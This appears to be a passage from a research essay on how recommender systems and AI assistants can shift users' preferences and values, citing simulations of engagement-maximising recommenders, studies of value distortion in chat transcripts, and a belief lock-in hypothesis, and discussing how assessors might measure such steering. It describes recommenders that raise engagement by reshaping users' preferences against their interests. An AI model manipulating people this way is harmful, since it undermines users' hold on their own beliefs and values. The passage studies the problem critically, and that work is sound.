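A company that tries several models on real users and keeps the one with the best results may be making a similar selection. Suppose a video platform tests models B and C. Model B has an error of 0.24 on the old population and 0.23 on the one it creates, while model C has errors of 0.26 and 0.20. The platform would choose B if it compared them on existing data, but C if it compared them after a month of use, only because C changes viewers more. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. An assessor who can see both sets of figures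 for every model the company considered can check how often steering decided the choice.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences can change. Their users choose more consistently when their preferences lie near either of two points, so a recommender can increase engagement by drawing people towards one of them. The researchers compared a recommender that looks only one step ahead with one that maximises engagement over a longer period. They also trained a long-term version whose objective gave equal weight to engagement and two other scores. These rated the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences and by those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

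| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the two other scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but judged by their initial preferences, its users would have been slightly better off with nothing. The recommender in the bottom row was trained on the same scores that the table reports, so its results are less impressive than they look. To decide which of these scores should count, we have to choose whose approval matters.

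A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. The model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated how safe the unpenalised ones were. For one of them, the three scores added up to 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. An operator using this method before launch could therefore identify the worse recommender but badly underestimate how much worse it was.

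Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Neither study can measure this, because both used only simulated users.

### Assistants and people's values

The more recent *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies transcripts of real conversations for signs that AI assistants weaken people's hold on their own beliefs, values and actions. One of its categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users hand over their moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the assistant. Suppose someone asks whether she ought to forgive her sister and adopts the assistant's answer. If she had no settled view, she has let the assistant make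 a judgement that was hers to make. One such exchange may do no harm, but the effects can build up over many. If a million people ask the same model similar questions, its leanings can push all their conclusions in the same direction.

A transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand, so *Who's in Charge?* mainly measures potential distortion, meaning how far a conversation creates an opening for influence. It treats actual influence separately, and counts a user acting on false beliefs, for instance, as a sign that those beliefs have taken hold. A high rate of potential distortion, like a high figure for performative power, would help an assessor decide where to look. To find out whether people's values had changed, she would have to ask them about their values before and after they used the assistant, and compare them with people who hadn't used it.

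*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies how views narrow across a whole population. It defines lock-in as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs through a feedback loop in which language models learn from what people write and people then learn from the models. In the paper's mathematical model, this loop leads to lock-in when combined with too much trust. In its simulations, the range of views shrinks before lock-in is complete, so falling diversity could serve as an early warning.

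The paper also examines WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and language models. It finds drops in conceptual diversity that coincided with the release of new model versions, and describes them as partial support for the hypothesis. The support is probably only partial because a new version can also attract different users or prompt people to use it for different tasks. Either could narrow the range of concepts in the conversations even if nobody changed their mind. A stronger test would follow the same people through a release while some of them kept the old version.

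A narrowing of users' opinions matters for value ambiguity because some of that ambiguity comes from disagreement between people. If the user and her husband both adopt an assistant's opinion about where parcels should go, the robot no longer faces a conflict, even though the couple may not have decided anything themselves.

### Choosing what to measure

People may also agree more because they have learned something. If a service publishes reliable safety tests, buyers will avoid dangerous products and become easier to predict. In the decomposition, this fall in prediction error would count as steering, though few people would object to it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give those patients extra care, and fewer of them return. They contrast this with a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors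 respond to a prediction by withdrawing treatment, the patient may die because of it.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views of such effects, which they take from the philosopher Khosrowi. On one view the effects can be valuable, and on the other modellers should counteract them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let the modeller's values undermine the model's credibility and the second may throw away real benefits. An assessor who has measured a change therefore still has to examine how it came about. For the delivery company, she could tell customers that their screens had always listed "home" first, then show them the addresses in random order. If most soon went back to choosing the office more often, the order of the list had probably caused much of the change. If they kept choosing home, she would know only that the new habit had lasted.

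An investigator has to make several choices before measuring performative power. On a video platform, she could count changes in what viewers watch or in what creators make. She could look at total viewing time or only at time spent on radical content. She must also decide which actions the platform could realistically take, since adding actions can raise its measured power but never lower it. Hardt and colleagues leave these choices to whoever investigates a particular market. They describe performative power as a way to flag cases for further investigation, and say that inferring harm from power requires further reasons.

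A single average can also hide who has changed. A performative power of 0.01 could mean that every customer shifts by one percentage point, or that one customer in a hundred switches entirely from the office to home and the rest don't change. The second case may be more serious, especially if those customers have something in common, such as needing to keep parcels away from someone at home. The assessor should therefore report the distribution of changes as well as the average, and ask the people who changed most what they had wanted before.
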